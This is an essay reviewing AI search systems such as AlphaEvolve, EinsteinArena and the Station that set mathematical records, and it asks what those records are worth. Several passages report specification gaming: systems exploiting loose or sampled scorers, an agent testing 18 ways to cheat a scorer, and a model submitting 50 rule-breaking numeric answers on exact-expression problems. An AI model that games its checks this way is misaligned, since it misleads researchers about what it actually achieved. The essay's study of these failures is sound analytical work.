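Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested two baselines that keep the LLM but remove most of the search around it. The first samples many separate programs from an LLM and keeps the best. The second also shows the LLM a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, regardless of score. They spent $20 per method on each of nine AlphaEvolve problems. The first baseline matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and the second did so on six. The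 second also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published values on four.

These results are weaker evidence against the elaborate systems than they first appear. The researchers could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem. The baselines matched ShinkaEvolve for $20 but still fell short of some records. On the first autocorrelation constant, the better baseline reached 1.519, which is worse than the 2009 bound of 1.50992. On the kissing number in eleven dimensions, both baselines stopped at 438 points, far short of AlphaEvolve's 593. *Distribution Matching Evolutionary Algorithms for Rare Event Sampling* (2026) tested the same kinds of baseline with 5,000 programs each and found that its new search method would probably beat both at almost any budget.

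Gideoni and colleagues got their most revealing result by changing the problem. For one inequality about functions and their Fourier transforms, search had lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then rewrote the scorer to cover a wider class of functions and to be easier to optimise. With the same $20 budget, every method they tried reached 0.3482, a gain about twenty times as large. In this case the big improvement was evidence of an idea, but people had supplied that idea before the search began.

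Georgiev and colleagues acknowledge that experts using traditional methods could probably have matched some of the improvements, and that beating the published bound on the first autocorrelation constant cost only a few dollars in calls to a cheap LLM. They see AlphaEvolve's advantage as scale, since preparing a new problem took at most a few hours on average.

### When a good score is not a true result

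A candidate can score well without being valid. Better checking can fix that, but it can't make a valid record useful. The objection to using records as a proxy for significance is mainly about valid records that nobody has any use for, though invalid ones are common enough that the two problems are easily confused.

Rounding is the usual cause, since computers store most numbers only approximately and many scorers therefore allow circles to overlap by a tiny amount. *ThetaEvolve* reports that OpenEvolve's scorer for 26 circles allows an error of 10⁻⁶, ShinkaEvolve's allows 10⁻⁷, and AlphaEvolve's allows none. With an allowance of 10⁻⁶, enlarging each of the 26 radii by 5 × 10⁻⁷ adds 0.000013 to their sum without moving any circle. That is about a hundred times EinsteinArena's gain on the 21 circles in a rectangle, so that gain would mean nothing if the scorer allowed an error of 10⁻⁶.

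Berthold and colleagues warn that their solvers tend to exploit this slack, so they tightened the constraints, adjusted the solutions in high-precision arithmetic, and accepted only packings that passed a check with zero tolerance.

Kissing configurations need still more care. Before EinsteinArena had its 604-point configuration in eleven dimensions, it received one whose spheres overlapped very slightly. Together AI, which runs EinsteinArena, says in *EinsteinArena* (2026) that ordinary computer arithmetic was too coarse to judge the candidate, and that staff had to upgrade the scorer overnight. Agents then reduced the overlap to about 10⁻⁵⁰, but any overlap makes a configuration invalid. It became valid only when agents replaced coordinates such as 1.9999… with whole numbers. This near miss was close to a valid configuration, but that isn't always so.

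Other faults come from checking a simpler condition than the one that matters. If a function has to be positive everywhere but the scorer tests it at only a thousand points, a search can find a function that is positive at those points and negative in between. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit scorers of this type, and also scorers that relied on the answers of a cheap LLM. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, collect 26 stories of surprising behavior from across AI research, many of them about systems that met an objective as written but not its purpose. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), which describes using AlphaEvolve on a problem in algebraic geometry, reports that the slowest part of the project was revising the score until it matched what the researchers wanted.

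A correct scorer can still be paired with the wrong record. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that audits its own tasks before it starts. For a problem about sets of binary words, the agent tried 18 ways of cheating the scorer, and all of them failed. But it also found that the task listed a record of 215 when EinsteinArena's leaderboard already had 223, so without the audit, a set of 216 would have looked like a discovery.

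Old tables cause a milder version of this trouble because some give only three decimals. In notes printed in *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), the agent claims to "BEAT" a target of 2.842 for 29 circles with a total of 2.84267. If the target was truncated, the two packings could be the same. Berthold and colleagues had the same difficulty with older circle-packing values and left the doubtful cases out of their list of improvements.

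One partial remedy is to require a minimum gain. *Epi* (2026), which presents another research agent, sets a "gain floor", the smallest improvement that counts. This is separate from the scorer's tolerance, which determines whether a candidate is valid. EinsteinArena has a similar threshold for taking first place. A floor excludes rounding noise, but it doesn't show which gains matter. For example, nine of Sander's ten records beat the old ones by more than 5%, so they would clear almost any floor.

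### True results that nobody can absorb

Terence Tao gave the best-known version of the worry about worth in a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026, published as *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026). Tao helps to keep the public table of optimization constants and worked on the AlphaEvolve study, so he does not oppose records. He is concerned with the goals of mathematics as a whole. According to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), he urged mathematicians to start asking philosophical questions about what those goals are.

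Tao calls one danger "proof indigestion". In *Two critical updates re: Astra and mathematics*, Marcus explains that this could happen if AI produces a great deal of material, much of it true but not necessarily useful. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of LLMs in formal mathematics, says that proofs may arrive faster than people can check them, explain them and take them up. Tao's warning is conditional on a hypothesis about what AI will be able to do.

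The invented table of 210 records is a small example of the same thing. Checking all 210 is easy, but few people have the time to notice that four of them contain something new. In Patel's March 2026 interview, *Terence Tao*, Tao says that producing ideas may no longer be the bottleneck in science, and that without an equal amount of verification the result is "slop". Records take almost no effort to verify, so the bottleneck for them is explaining and using them.

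Tao also separates solving open problems from building theory, as Marcus reports. The survey adds his warning that optimising for achievements one can benchmark may separate goals of mathematics that have usually been met together. This is easiest to see with famous problems. Mathematicians prize them partly because many capable people have failed to solve them with existing methods, so a solution will probably need a new method that others will want to learn. Solving such a problem has therefore tended to go with understanding it and adding to the theory, which made it safe to celebrate the solution alone. If a program can find the solution without the understanding or the theory, celebrating solutions no longer guarantees either. The weakness is greater for records, since most were never famous and few people had tried and failed to improve them.

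Two true results about the same question can differ greatly in value. In the 1820s Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then used the symmetries of an equation's solutions to explain which equations do have such a formula. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), an essay by a mathematician, observes that people have essentially forgotten Abel's original proof, while Galois's framework transformed algebra. A score based only on whether the question was settled would have given Abel full credit and Galois none, because Abel had settled it first.

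### Cost is not worth

A result can be cheap and still be useful. A bound that a program found for $3 can go into a proof as safely as one that took three years. The Goodhart argument is only that a record has become weaker evidence of worth, so some cheap records can still be worth a lot.

An extra digit is useful if it can settle a question. In the same interview, Tao tells the story of Johannes Kepler, who believed that the planets' orbits fitted between nested cubes, tetrahedra and other regular solids. Tycho Brahe's observations, which were ten times more precise than any before them, showed that the theory was off by about 10%, and Kepler went on to find that the orbits are ellipses. Tao thinks the extra decimal place was essential.

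The same is true of bounds. Any function that gave an upper bound below π/2 for the first autocorrelation constant would have refuted the old conjecture, however small the margin and however little computation the search took. Lowering the bound from 1.5028629 to 1.5028609 did not refute any conjecture, because nobody had conjectured a value between the two.

The tools can also be worth more than the records they set. Berthold and colleagues note that packing problems arise in cutting cloth and metal, loading containers and laying out circuits, usually with extra constraints that the mathematical versions leave out. A solver that handles such problems well is useful even to people who don't care how 27 circles fit in a square, and trying to set that record is an easy way to test the solver.

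Automated search has made records weaker evidence of significance, but it may also restore some of their value as evidence. Georgiev and colleagues suggest running systems like theirs over large classes of problems and labelling the ones the systems fail on as "AlphaEvolve-hard". A bound that has survived dozens of competent searches is somewhat like a famous old problem, because the known methods have failed on it and whoever improves it has probably done something different. A clearly better total for 26 circles, a heavily searched case, would therefore deserve a mathematician's attention, while another total for 105 circles would be almost uninformative.

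## The case that some records lead to new mathematics

Attempts to improve a bound have led to some of the best-known mathematics of this century. Sometimes a bound comes so close to the value achieved by a known configuration that people suspect the two are equal and look for a proof. Sometimes existing methods can't improve a bound any further, so progress requires a new method. More recently, people have noticed patterns in a program's constructions and proved theorems about them. In all of these cases, the size of the improvement was a poor guide to its value.

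### A bound that was one part in a million too high

The best packing of equal balls in eight dimensions puts their centres on the E8 lattice, the set of points whose eight coordinates are either all integers or all halves of odd integers, and add up to an even number. The lattice has one point per unit of volume, and its closest points are √2 apart. Balls of diameter √2 centred on these points fill about 25% of the space.

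In 2003, Cohn and Elkies, in *New upper bounds on sphere packings I*, reduced the problem of proving an upper bound to a search for a function. The method, called the linear programming bound, uses a function f and its Fourier transform f̂, which describes f as a mixture of waves. Both must shrink quickly at long distances, and for some distance r they must satisfy three conditions:

- f(0) = f̂(0) > 0
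- f(x) ≤ 0 whenever |x| ≥ r
- f̂(t) ≥ 0 for every t.

If such a function exists, then balls of diameter r cannot average more than one per unit of volume.

The proof is short when the centres form a lattice. Suppose the lattice has one centre per volume V and no two centres are closer than r. By the Poisson summation formula, the sum of f over the lattice equals 1/V times the sum of f̂ over the dual lattice. Only f(0) can be positive in the first sum, so that sum is at most f(0). No term in the second sum is negative, so after division by V it is at least f̂(0)/V, which equals f(0)/V. Therefore f(0) ≥ f(0)/V, and V is at least 1. A similar argument covers packings that aren't lattices.

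In one dimension, the tent function f(x) = 1 − |x|, cut off at −1 and 1, satisfies the conditions with r = 1. This proves that intervals of length 1 cannot average more than one per unit of length, and that bound is exact. In higher dimensions, Cohn and Elkies searched numerically for functions with r as small as possible, and got the best upper bounds then known in dimensions 4 to 36. Most were well above the densities of the best known packings. But in dimension 8 the bound was only 1.000001 times the density of E8, and in dimension 24 it was 1.0007 times the density of the Leech lattice. The previous bounds were 1.2% and 27% above these densities.

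Cohn and Elkies conjectured that the method could give the exact answer in dimensions 8 and 24. Their evidence was the small gaps and the fact that an older linear programming method had already given the exact kissing numbers in those dimensions. They also worked out what properties a function that gave the exact answer would need. For E8, both sides of the Poisson formula would have to equal f(0), so every other term would be zero. The function and its Fourier transform would therefore both vanish at every distance between distinct points of the lattice (√2, √4, √6 and so on), because E8 is its own dual.

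Maryna Viazovska found a function with these properties and published it in *The sphere packing problem in dimension 8* (2016). One factor of it is sin²(π|x|²/2), which is zero at exactly those distances. The other is an integral built from modular forms, functions whose many symmetries let her control the Fourier transform as well. About a week later, she and four colleagues solved dimension 24 in a similar way. They later extended the ideas to prove that E8 and the Leech lattice also minimise energy for a large family of repelling forces.

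Viazovska lowered the upper bound on sphere-packing density in dimension 8 by about one part in a million. A research agent that ignores gains below some minimum could easily have discarded her result. It was valuable because it settled which packing is densest in that dimension and used a new method.

In the other 31 dimensions that Cohn and Elkies covered, their bounds have not led to an exact answer. Cohn and Triantafillou (2019), in *Dual linear programming bounds for sphere packing via modular forms*, proved limits on how good the linear programming bound can be. In dimensions 12 and 16, for example, no choice of function in the bound can prove that the best known lattices are optimal. They also observe that the bound seems to vary smoothly with the dimension, with dimensions 8 and 24 on the same curve as the rest. This suggests that the packings in those two dimensions are unusually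 good, rather than that the bound is unusually strong there.

The method is useful even where it isn't exact. Cohn and Zhao showed in *Sphere packing bounds via spherical codes* (2012) that in every dimension it is at least as strong as a 1978 bound that had long been the best in high dimensions. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve, searching for functions of this kind, matched the 2003 values to four digits in low dimensions and improved on them in higher ones, but they don't claim a qualitatively new result.

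### Cap sets from both sides

A cap set in n coordinates is a selection from 3ⁿ points in which no three different points add up to zero. Before 2016, the best upper bounds on the size of a cap set were 3ⁿ divided by slightly more than n, so nobody could rule out a growth rate of 3. Those bounds came from Fourier analysis, and years of work had improved them only slightly.

In May 2016, Ernie Croot, Vsevolod Lev and Péter Pál Pach used a short argument about polynomials to solve a related problem in which the coordinates wrap round at 4. Within weeks, Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt independently adapted the argument to cap sets and proved that the growth rate is at most about 2.756.

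Terence Tao soon rewrote the proof in a more symmetric form. For three points x, y and z, multiply together the n factors

1 − (xᵢ + yᵢ + zᵢ)²

with arithmetic wrapping round at 3. Any nonzero number squared is then 1, so the product is 1 if the three points add up to zero and 0 if they don't. Within a cap set, three points add up to zero only when they are all the same point. If we put the product in a three-dimensional table, with the points of the cap set along each side, the table has ones on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else.

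Expanding the product gives terms of total degree at most 2n, so each term has degree at most 2n/3 in the coordinates of at least one of the three points. Let M be the number of ways to choose n exponents, each 0, 1 or 2, that add up to at most 2n/3. By grouping the terms, we can write the table as a sum of at most 3M pieces, each a function of one point multiplied by a function of the other two. A diagonal table with N ones needs at least N such pieces, much as an N × N identity matrix has rank N. The cap set therefore has at most 3M points. The exponents average 1, so a typical choice adds up to about n. Choices that add up to 2n/3 or less are rare enough that M grows like 2.755ⁿ instead of 3ⁿ.

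This bound is weak in small cases. With eight coordinates, M is 927, so the bound allows a cap set to have up to 2,781 points. A much simpler argument lowers the limit to 1,008. Fixing two of the eight coordinates divides the space into nine six-coordinate slices, and the largest cap set in six coordinates has 112 points, so the whole set can have at most 9 × 112 = 1,008. A program that scored upper-bound methods on eight coordinates would therefore have rejected the method that settled whether the growth rate was below 3.

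The lower bound has moved far less. Yves Edel raised it to 2.2174 in 2004, Fred Tyrrell to 2.2180 in 2022, and the FunSearch team to 2.2202 in 2023. FunSearch's best-known result is a cap set of 512 points in eight coordinates, where the previous record was 496. Joining copies of that set gives a lower bound of only 512^(1/8), or about 2.181, on the growth rate. The much older set of 112 points in six coordinates gives 2.195, so the 512-point set did not improve the bound.

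The figure of 2.2202 came from a different building block and an idea contributed by people. They read one of the programs FunSearch had found and noticed an unexpected symmetry in its output, which stayed the same when they rotated certain coordinates within groups of three. By searching only among sets with that symmetry, they reached much larger cases. Here a record led to a structural observation, but the observation served mainly to set another record.

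Within weeks of the 2016 proof of the cap set upper bound, other mathematicians had applied its polynomial argument to the sunflower problem, a well-known problem about families of sets, and had ruled out one proposed approach to multiplying matrices quickly. Ellenberg worked on both that proof and FunSearch, which improved the lower bound. The lower-bound records have not led to anything comparable.

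### Lines in finite spaces

The best examples of people learning from a machine's construction come from the 67-problem study by Georgiev and colleagues. One problem is to find how small a Kakeya set can be, where a Kakeya set is one that contains a line in every direction. The set lies in a space with d coordinates, each taken from a number system with q elements. When q is prime, this number system uses ordinary arithmetic that wraps round at q.

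The researchers ran AlphaEvolve in generaliser mode, on many primes at once. In three dimensions, it found a Kakeya set of size p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 for every prime p that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. For p = 13, that is 697 of the 2,197 points. Deep Think, a Google reasoning model, derived the formula and a proof, and AlphaProof, another Google system, formalised the proof in Lean. No person had to supply the proof, but the gain was small because the two leading terms were already in the literature.

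In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof revealed a connection to elliptic curves, which explained why the error terms were more complicated than a polynomial. The proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked it by hand. They also found the construction was close to a published one they had not given to AlphaEvolve.

Work on Nikodym sets led to a better theorem. For every point x in the space, a Nikodym set contains all of some line through x, except possibly x itself. These sets seem to have to fill almost the whole space, so the aim is to delete as many points as possible. In *New Nikodym set constructions over finite fields*, Tao (2025) explains which parts of the work people did and which programs did.

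In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve deleted the eight surfaces z = xⁱy for nonzero integers i from −4 to 4, which suggested a Nikodym set of about q³ − 8q² points. Deep Think wrote a proof, then let the number of surfaces vary and arrived at q³ − 2q² log q, using an argument it labelled as heuristic.

People who read the argument saw that they could prove the same bound by deleting points at random, each with probability slightly less than 2 log q/q. A line through a given point contains q − 1 other points, and the chance that all of them survive is slightly more than 1/q². About q² lines pass through each point, so some of these lines will probably keep all their other points. For large q, the chance of failure is so small that every point can have such a line at once.

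The surfaces AlphaEvolve chose suggested a way to do better than random deletion. A line meets a surface where some polynomial in one variable has a root. A line misses a typical quadratic surface about half the time, because about half of all quadratics have no root in the number system. If we delete the same number of points at random, the line misses them with probability 1/e, or about 37%. Quadratic surfaces should therefore let us delete more points before too few lines are left. In three dimensions, this heuristic predicts that the number we can delete rises from 2q² log q to about 2.89q² log q.

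Deep Think found a flaw in this plan. If x lies on one of the deleted surfaces, nearly every line through x meets that surface at a second point and so is no longer usable. Tao dealt with this by randomly putting some points back and repairing the few remaining failures separately. The standard estimates from algebraic geometry were also too weak, so he replaced them with a symmetry argument. He proved that one can delete about 2.44q² log q points for odd q. This is more than random deletion allows but less than the heuristic predicts, and the larger figure remains a conjecture.

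Tao describes the final proof as entirely human, but says that the programs' partial results and heuristics were instrumental in finding it. Random deletion beats AlphaEvolve's own bound of q³ − 8q² once q is large. AlphaEvolve's useful contribution was the idea of deleting algebraic surfaces.

A similar exercise in the plane produced nothing new. AlphaEvolve found a good Nikodym set, but Ferdinand Ihringer pointed out that it was a special case of a known construction. When q is a perfect square, the best sets omit about q^(3/2) points, and AlphaEvolve's sets omitted far fewer until the researchers told it that such a set existed.

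### A gain in the eighth decimal place

The sum-difference exponents compare amounts of information. Let X and Y be random whole numbers, which may depend on each other. The entropy of X is roughly the average number of bits needed to record its value. The exponent is the smallest number C such that whenever X, Y and X + Y each have entropy at most h, X − Y has entropy at most Ch. C is at most 2, because X and Y together determine X − Y.

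For example, if (X, Y) is equally likely to be (0,0), (0,1) or (1,0), then X, Y and X + Y each take two values, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, and each has an entropy of 0.918 bits. X − Y takes three equally likely values and has an entropy of 1.585 bits. The exponent is therefore at least the ratio of these entropies, which is about 1.726.

The best lower bound before the study was 1.77898, and AlphaEvolve improved it only in the eighth decimal place. It made a larger improvement in the version where X + 2Y must also have low entropy, raising the lower bound from 1.61226 to 1.668. Georgiev and colleagues then asked for a program that could handle hundreds of versions of the problem at once, with other combinations of X and Y in place of X − Y.

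Many of the resulting distributions looked like bell curves on a grid of whole numbers. This suggested a general lower bound, and Tao guessed a matching upper bound and proved it with existing methods. For the combination X + (a/b)Y, with a/b in lowest terms and not equal to 0 or 1, the exponent is less than 2 by an amount comparable to 1/log(2 + |a| + |b|). This result describes a whole family of exponents and did not depend on knowing one of them to eight decimal places.

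CASPAC, a program for computational mathematics, has since improved the upper bound on the original exponent, which AlphaEvolve had left at 11/6, or 1.8333. *A New Record for the Katz–Tao Sum–Difference Exponent* (Farnamfar, 2026) presents CASPAC's proof of an upper bound of 1.82635 that covers the whole numbers. The proof combines standard entropy inequalities into one long identity with rational coefficients, and separate programs checked it in exact arithmetic. The gain is much larger than AlphaEvolve's, but it is too early to know whether the method will help with other problems.

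### Testing an inequality before proving it

Tao and his co-authors on the 67-problem study also describe a more routine use for these searches, which is to look for counterexamples to an inequality before trying to prove it. Finding one saves the effort of attempting an impossible proof. If none exists, the program's best candidates may show what an extremiser looks like.

One such problem compares the roots of a polynomial, which must add up to zero, with its critical points, where its derivative is zero. In one version, the goal is to find how large the sum of the fourth powers of the critical points' absolute values can be, relative to the same sum for the roots. For degree 5, a standard argument gives an upper bound of 0.6. The researchers believed this was the best possible bound, but AlphaEvolve couldn't find a polynomial that came near it.

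Its best polynomials showed why. The standard argument is exact only when all roots have the same absolute value, and five nonzero real numbers with the same absolute value can't add to zero. The closest substitute has roots 3, 3, −2, −2 and −2. Its critical points are 3, 1, −2 and −2, so the two sums are 210 and 114, a ratio of about 0.543. From examples like this, Georgiev and colleagues conjectured two sharper inequalities, and Tang later proved both by a new method.

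Sometimes the program gives a formula for the extremiser. For the Hausdorff–Young inequality, which limits the size of a function's Fourier transform, AlphaEvolve proposed the correct bell-shaped function within a couple of rounds. An ordinary optimiser would have returned a list of the function's values, and a person would have had to recognise the curve. However, this inequality is in the textbooks, and the researchers think the LLM recognised it.

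The Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality is a harder test, and the LLM did not seem to make the connection there. The best constant is (11 + √61)/12, or about 1.5675, though it was once conjectured to be 1.5. AlphaEvolve reached 1.508, which was enough to refute the old conjecture but well short of the true value. With hints from the literature, it reached about 1.533. A failed search for a counterexample is therefore only weak evidence that an inequality is true.

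A successful search can also mislead. On a problem about sums and products in finite number systems, AlphaEvolve seemed to beat an exponent of 3/2. The researchers concluded that the advantage came from the moderate sizes they had tested and would disappear as the sets grew.

### How many of the 67 problems led anywhere?

Anyone looking back can pick out a few records that led to good mathematics and ignore the rest. The 67-problem study helps answer this objection because it reports failures as well as successes. AlphaEvolve beat the best published value in at least one case on roughly twenty of the problems. Three problems led to later theorems that the study connects to AlphaEvolve's output: Tao's results on Nikodym sets and sum-difference exponents, and Tang's inequalities. That is about 4% of all the problems, or 15% of those where AlphaEvolve beat a published value.

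Other follow-up work mostly produced further records. AlphaEvolve raised a lower bound from 1.14465 to 1.1584 on one problem about sums and differences of sets. Two later papers raised the bound to 1.17308 using methods closer to the original human constructions. Johann Schellhorn refined AlphaEvolve's packings of hexagons after noticing that one was not completely symmetric.

The 4% figure could mislead in either direction. It is too low as a success rate for open problems, because the 67 include solved ones that the researchers used as tests, and more sequels may appear. But Tao wrote two of the three, and few mathematicians are as likely to find a theorem in a strange construction. The researchers also picked the problems from the literature, so the count doesn't show what a program would achieve if it chose its own.

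Georgiev and colleagues say AlphaEvolve excels at finding constructions that were already within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had taken the time to look for. They say it probably isn't the right tool for problems that need a deep new insight. The cap set upper bound needed such an insight, which people supplied.

Hindsight is a weaker objection to the sphere-packing case. Thirteen years before Viazovska's proof, Cohn and Elkies published numerical bounds for 33 different dimensions and singled out two as probably exact. Both predictions were correct. Nobody made a similar prediction about Nikodym sets, where the useful idea became clear only after people had studied the construction.

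## What search systems have worked on and who chose it

Researchers picked all 67 problems in the AlphaEvolve study, so its many bounds and packings cannot show what AlphaEvolve would have worked on by itself. A system's record-setting counts as drift only if the system keeps returning to records when it could work on anything. Records may also pile up because its builders asked for them or reused a list made for an earlier system.

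### Who picked the problems

*The Station* (Chung and Du, 2025) describes an environment where several LLM agents do research together. *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies another multi-agent system, Qiushi Engine, to kissing numbers and reports new lower bounds in nineteen dimensions. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, from attempts at about 4,000 problems, under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The table compares these three with the systems and problem sets already described.

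| System or problem set | Date | Who chose the targets | How they were scored | Share asking for a bound or configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | November 2025 | The researchers, from the literature | A program returns a number | Nearly all of 67 |
| The Station | November 2025 | Its builders, from AlphaEvolve's problems | AlphaEvolve's circle-packing scorer | 2 of 2 in mathematics |
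| EinsteinArena | March 2026 | Its builders, from AlphaEvolve's problems | Public scorers | 15 of 15 |
| HorizonMath | 2026 | AI agents drafted a list and experts cut it | Three kinds of automatic check | A minority of 113 |
| Qiushi Engine | September 2026 | The researchers | Written arguments and finite certificates | All |
| OpenAI's unreleased model | October 2026 | OpenAI | Lean proofs for many manuscripts | Mixed |

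No system in the table was free to choose its own subject. HorizonMath comes closest, because two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, searched the web and compiled the first long list of problems. But Wang and colleagues had already required every problem to have an explicit answer that a short program can check, which ruled out proofs, and experts then shortened the list.

OpenAI counted 722 manuscripts in its October release, while news reports the next day spoke of more than 300 findings. About 18% of the attempted problems led to a manuscript, assuming no problem had more than one. OpenAI warns that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. As well as records, the release includes a claimed proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry.

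### One list, used many times

Much of the table goes back to the choice of problems for AlphaEvolve. Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025) describes the AlphaEvolve study as focused on upper and lower bounds, maxima and minima. EinsteinArena took all 15 of its problems from AlphaEvolve's work. The Station's first mathematical targets were AlphaEvolve's packings of 26 and 32 circles, with the same scorer. Its builders later gave it 12 more construction problems from the AlphaEvolve catalogue.

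*Organon* (2026) presents another search system and tests it on three of the same kinds of problem: circle packing, an autocorrelation constant and the Heilbronn problem (placing points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible). For 26 circles, the system reached 2.635314, below AlphaEvolve's 2.635863. This result can be compared directly with the scores of AlphaEvolve and three other systems. Builders have a good reason to reuse these problems, since a new problem has no published scores from rival systems.

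The 15 problems in EinsteinArena, the 14 in the Station and the three in *Organon* are therefore closer to one choice, made by AlphaEvolve's builders and copied by others, rather than 32 separate pieces of evidence for drift. If there is drift here, it comes from people choosing the problems. The copying does lead to more records, because each new system tries to beat the last one on the same problems.

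The public table *Optimization Constants in Mathematics* could have the same effect on a larger scale. Davis, Ivanisvili and Tao started the repository in January 2026, partly to invite work of this kind. Wang and colleagues note that it supplies no scorers, so somebody has to write one before a program can search for a better value. Because the repository collects only constants, a system that worked through the whole table would produce only better bounds, though it would be doing what people had asked.

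### What a mixed list produced

HorizonMath is more informative because its problems have three kinds of answer. Most ask for an exact expression for a number known only as a decimal. One gives an integral worth about 1.77425, and the accepted answer is

Γ(1/4)²/(8√π) + Γ(3/4)²/√π,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The checker compares an answer with the known value to as many as 20 digits.

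In other problems, the goal is a better bound. In one, a program must write seven rows of six whole numbers, each row starting at 0 and increasing, so that no difference between two numbers in a row occurs again in that row or any other. The largest number should be as small as possible. The published best is 112, so 111 would pass. The remaining problems are about whether an object exists at all, and a candidate passes only if it has every required property. One example is a set of three 10 × 10 Latin squares, any two of which pair up every combination of symbols exactly once.

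The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol Max, solved 13 of the 113 problems. Seven of the 13 were calibration problems that people had already solved. Of its six results on unsolved problems, two were better bounds and four were exact expressions. These results don't suggest that bounds are easier for the model, but six are too few to conclude much. Each model also had to try every problem, so none could spend more effort on the kind it did best.

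On problems that asked for an exact expression, the models often took the easier route of returning a program that calculated the decimal numerically. One version of GPT-5.6 Sol gave 10 correct solutions and 50 answers that matched the numbers but broke the rules. Wang and colleagues had to add a second LLM to catch the rule-breaking answers.

### How EinsteinArena and the Station work

An agent joins EinsteinArena by solving a small computational puzzle, which discourages spam. It can then read the open problems. Each problem has a description, a required answer format, a statement of whether high or low scores are better, and a scorer. Agents can download the scorer and the best solutions so far, work on their own computers, and submit an answer when they have an improvement. The server reruns the scorer in an isolated environment and updates the leaderboard.

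Each problem also has a discussion board where agents post failed attempts and half-finished ideas, which a leaderboard would not record. Agents can therefore build on each other's partial results.

Agents may work on any of the 15 problems, all of which are numerical. Their activity isn't clear evidence of what they prefer, because the leaderboard doesn't show whether an agent or its owner picked the problem, and the site doesn't collect information about who owns an agent. Bianchi and colleagues acknowledge that a public leaderboard may encourage "short-horizon score chasing" instead of slower and more promising work.

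The Station gives its agents more freedom to choose their methods. The 2025 experiments used five agents, built on models from Google and OpenAI, that took turns in a fixed order. An agent moves between "rooms", where it can run code, write private notes, send mail, argue in a public forum, or submit a paper to an archive. A separate LLM reviews the papers and rejects weak ones. When an agent reaches its age limit, a new one can inherit its notes.

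Two rules keep the agents from all doing the same thing. For its first 50 ticks, an agent cannot see the work of agents outside its own line. If the best score does not improve for a set period, such as 100 ticks, every agent receives a message to drop the leading method and try something simpler.

People still set the Station's goal, but its design limits what they can choose. Chung and Du say it works best when a program can score each submission with a single number within about two hours. Builders who want to demonstrate such a system will naturally choose a problem with a good scorer. This is the strongest support in the table for the drift argument, though it concerns people's choices.

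### What agents do when nobody sets a task

Chung and Du also ran what they call an Open Station, with no research goal. They told the agents in a short text, "There is no task, no mandate, and no user." Five agents, each on a different model from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, ran for 700 ticks and could execute any code they liked.

The agents in this Open Station did not look for records. They began by agreeing on names and ways to share notes, and then noticed that the same action used different amounts of their text budget at different times. This happened because the system added other agents' public messages to each agent's input, and those messages varied in length. The agents instead wrote that the Station had a "metabolism", and later that it was conscious. They arranged for only one agent at a time to do anything substantial. This reduced the number of messages, so the amount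 each action used became steadier, and the agents took that as confirmation of their theory. Agents in two more Open Stations also ended up focusing mainly on consciousness.

These runs count against the idea that LLM agents pursue records whenever people leave them alone. They provide little evidence about mathematics, because nobody asked the agents to do any, and the agents had no scorers or tables of best values. Features such as a Reflection Chamber and inherited names may also have pushed the agents toward questions about themselves.

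Du and Chung's *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) provides better evidence on the pull of easy questions. They gave the Station broad questions from three published machine-learning papers, hid the papers' findings, and counted how many of those findings the agents rediscovered. They worried about the "streetlight effect", in which agents pursue easier questions and then justify them as important.

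They made two changes to prevent it. A supervisor agent kept the other agents on a research direction for a minimum time, and every 50 ticks the agents had to review whether human researchers would care about their work. The Station recovered 62.7% of the hidden findings on average, against 15.4% for OpenAI's Codex Multiagent-v2. On one task, removing both changes lowered the Station's score from 75.8% to 57.9%. The other systems scored below 20% on that task, so the Station kept most of its lead without the changes.

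Its worst result, 41.9%, is the closest these experiments come to showing drift. The question was how a type of neural network represents time when it has to remember inputs. The agents could train networks and measure how well the networks remembered, and they often spent their effort improving that performance, which nobody had asked them to do, instead of explaining how the memory worked. But this was machine learning rather than mathematics, people had chosen the question, and the agents still recovered some of the explanation.

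Lenat's AM chose among mathematical subjects in the 1970s, using heuristics he had written. No published experiment seems to have let a current system choose its own mathematical subject and then counted its choices.

### Lean can check famous theorems too

Whether a program can check a result is no longer a good way to separate records from most other mathematics, although part of the case for drift relied on that distinction. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues that discovery systems can work only in domains with evaluators, and it includes formal proofs among the things an evaluator can check. A system that needs an automatic check could therefore, in principle, work on anything a mathematician can state and prove in Lean.

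On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude, the company's LLM. The proof has about 17 million lines. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that the zeta function is zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers with real part 1/2. The function is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers.

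Lean would also accept a correct proof of the wrong statement, or a proof that assumed the result as an axiom. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT checked for both faults. He compiled all 175,187 files and confirmed that the theorem was the Riemann hypothesis as defined in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker accepted the proof in just over three minutes and another in about 28. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof on November 21.

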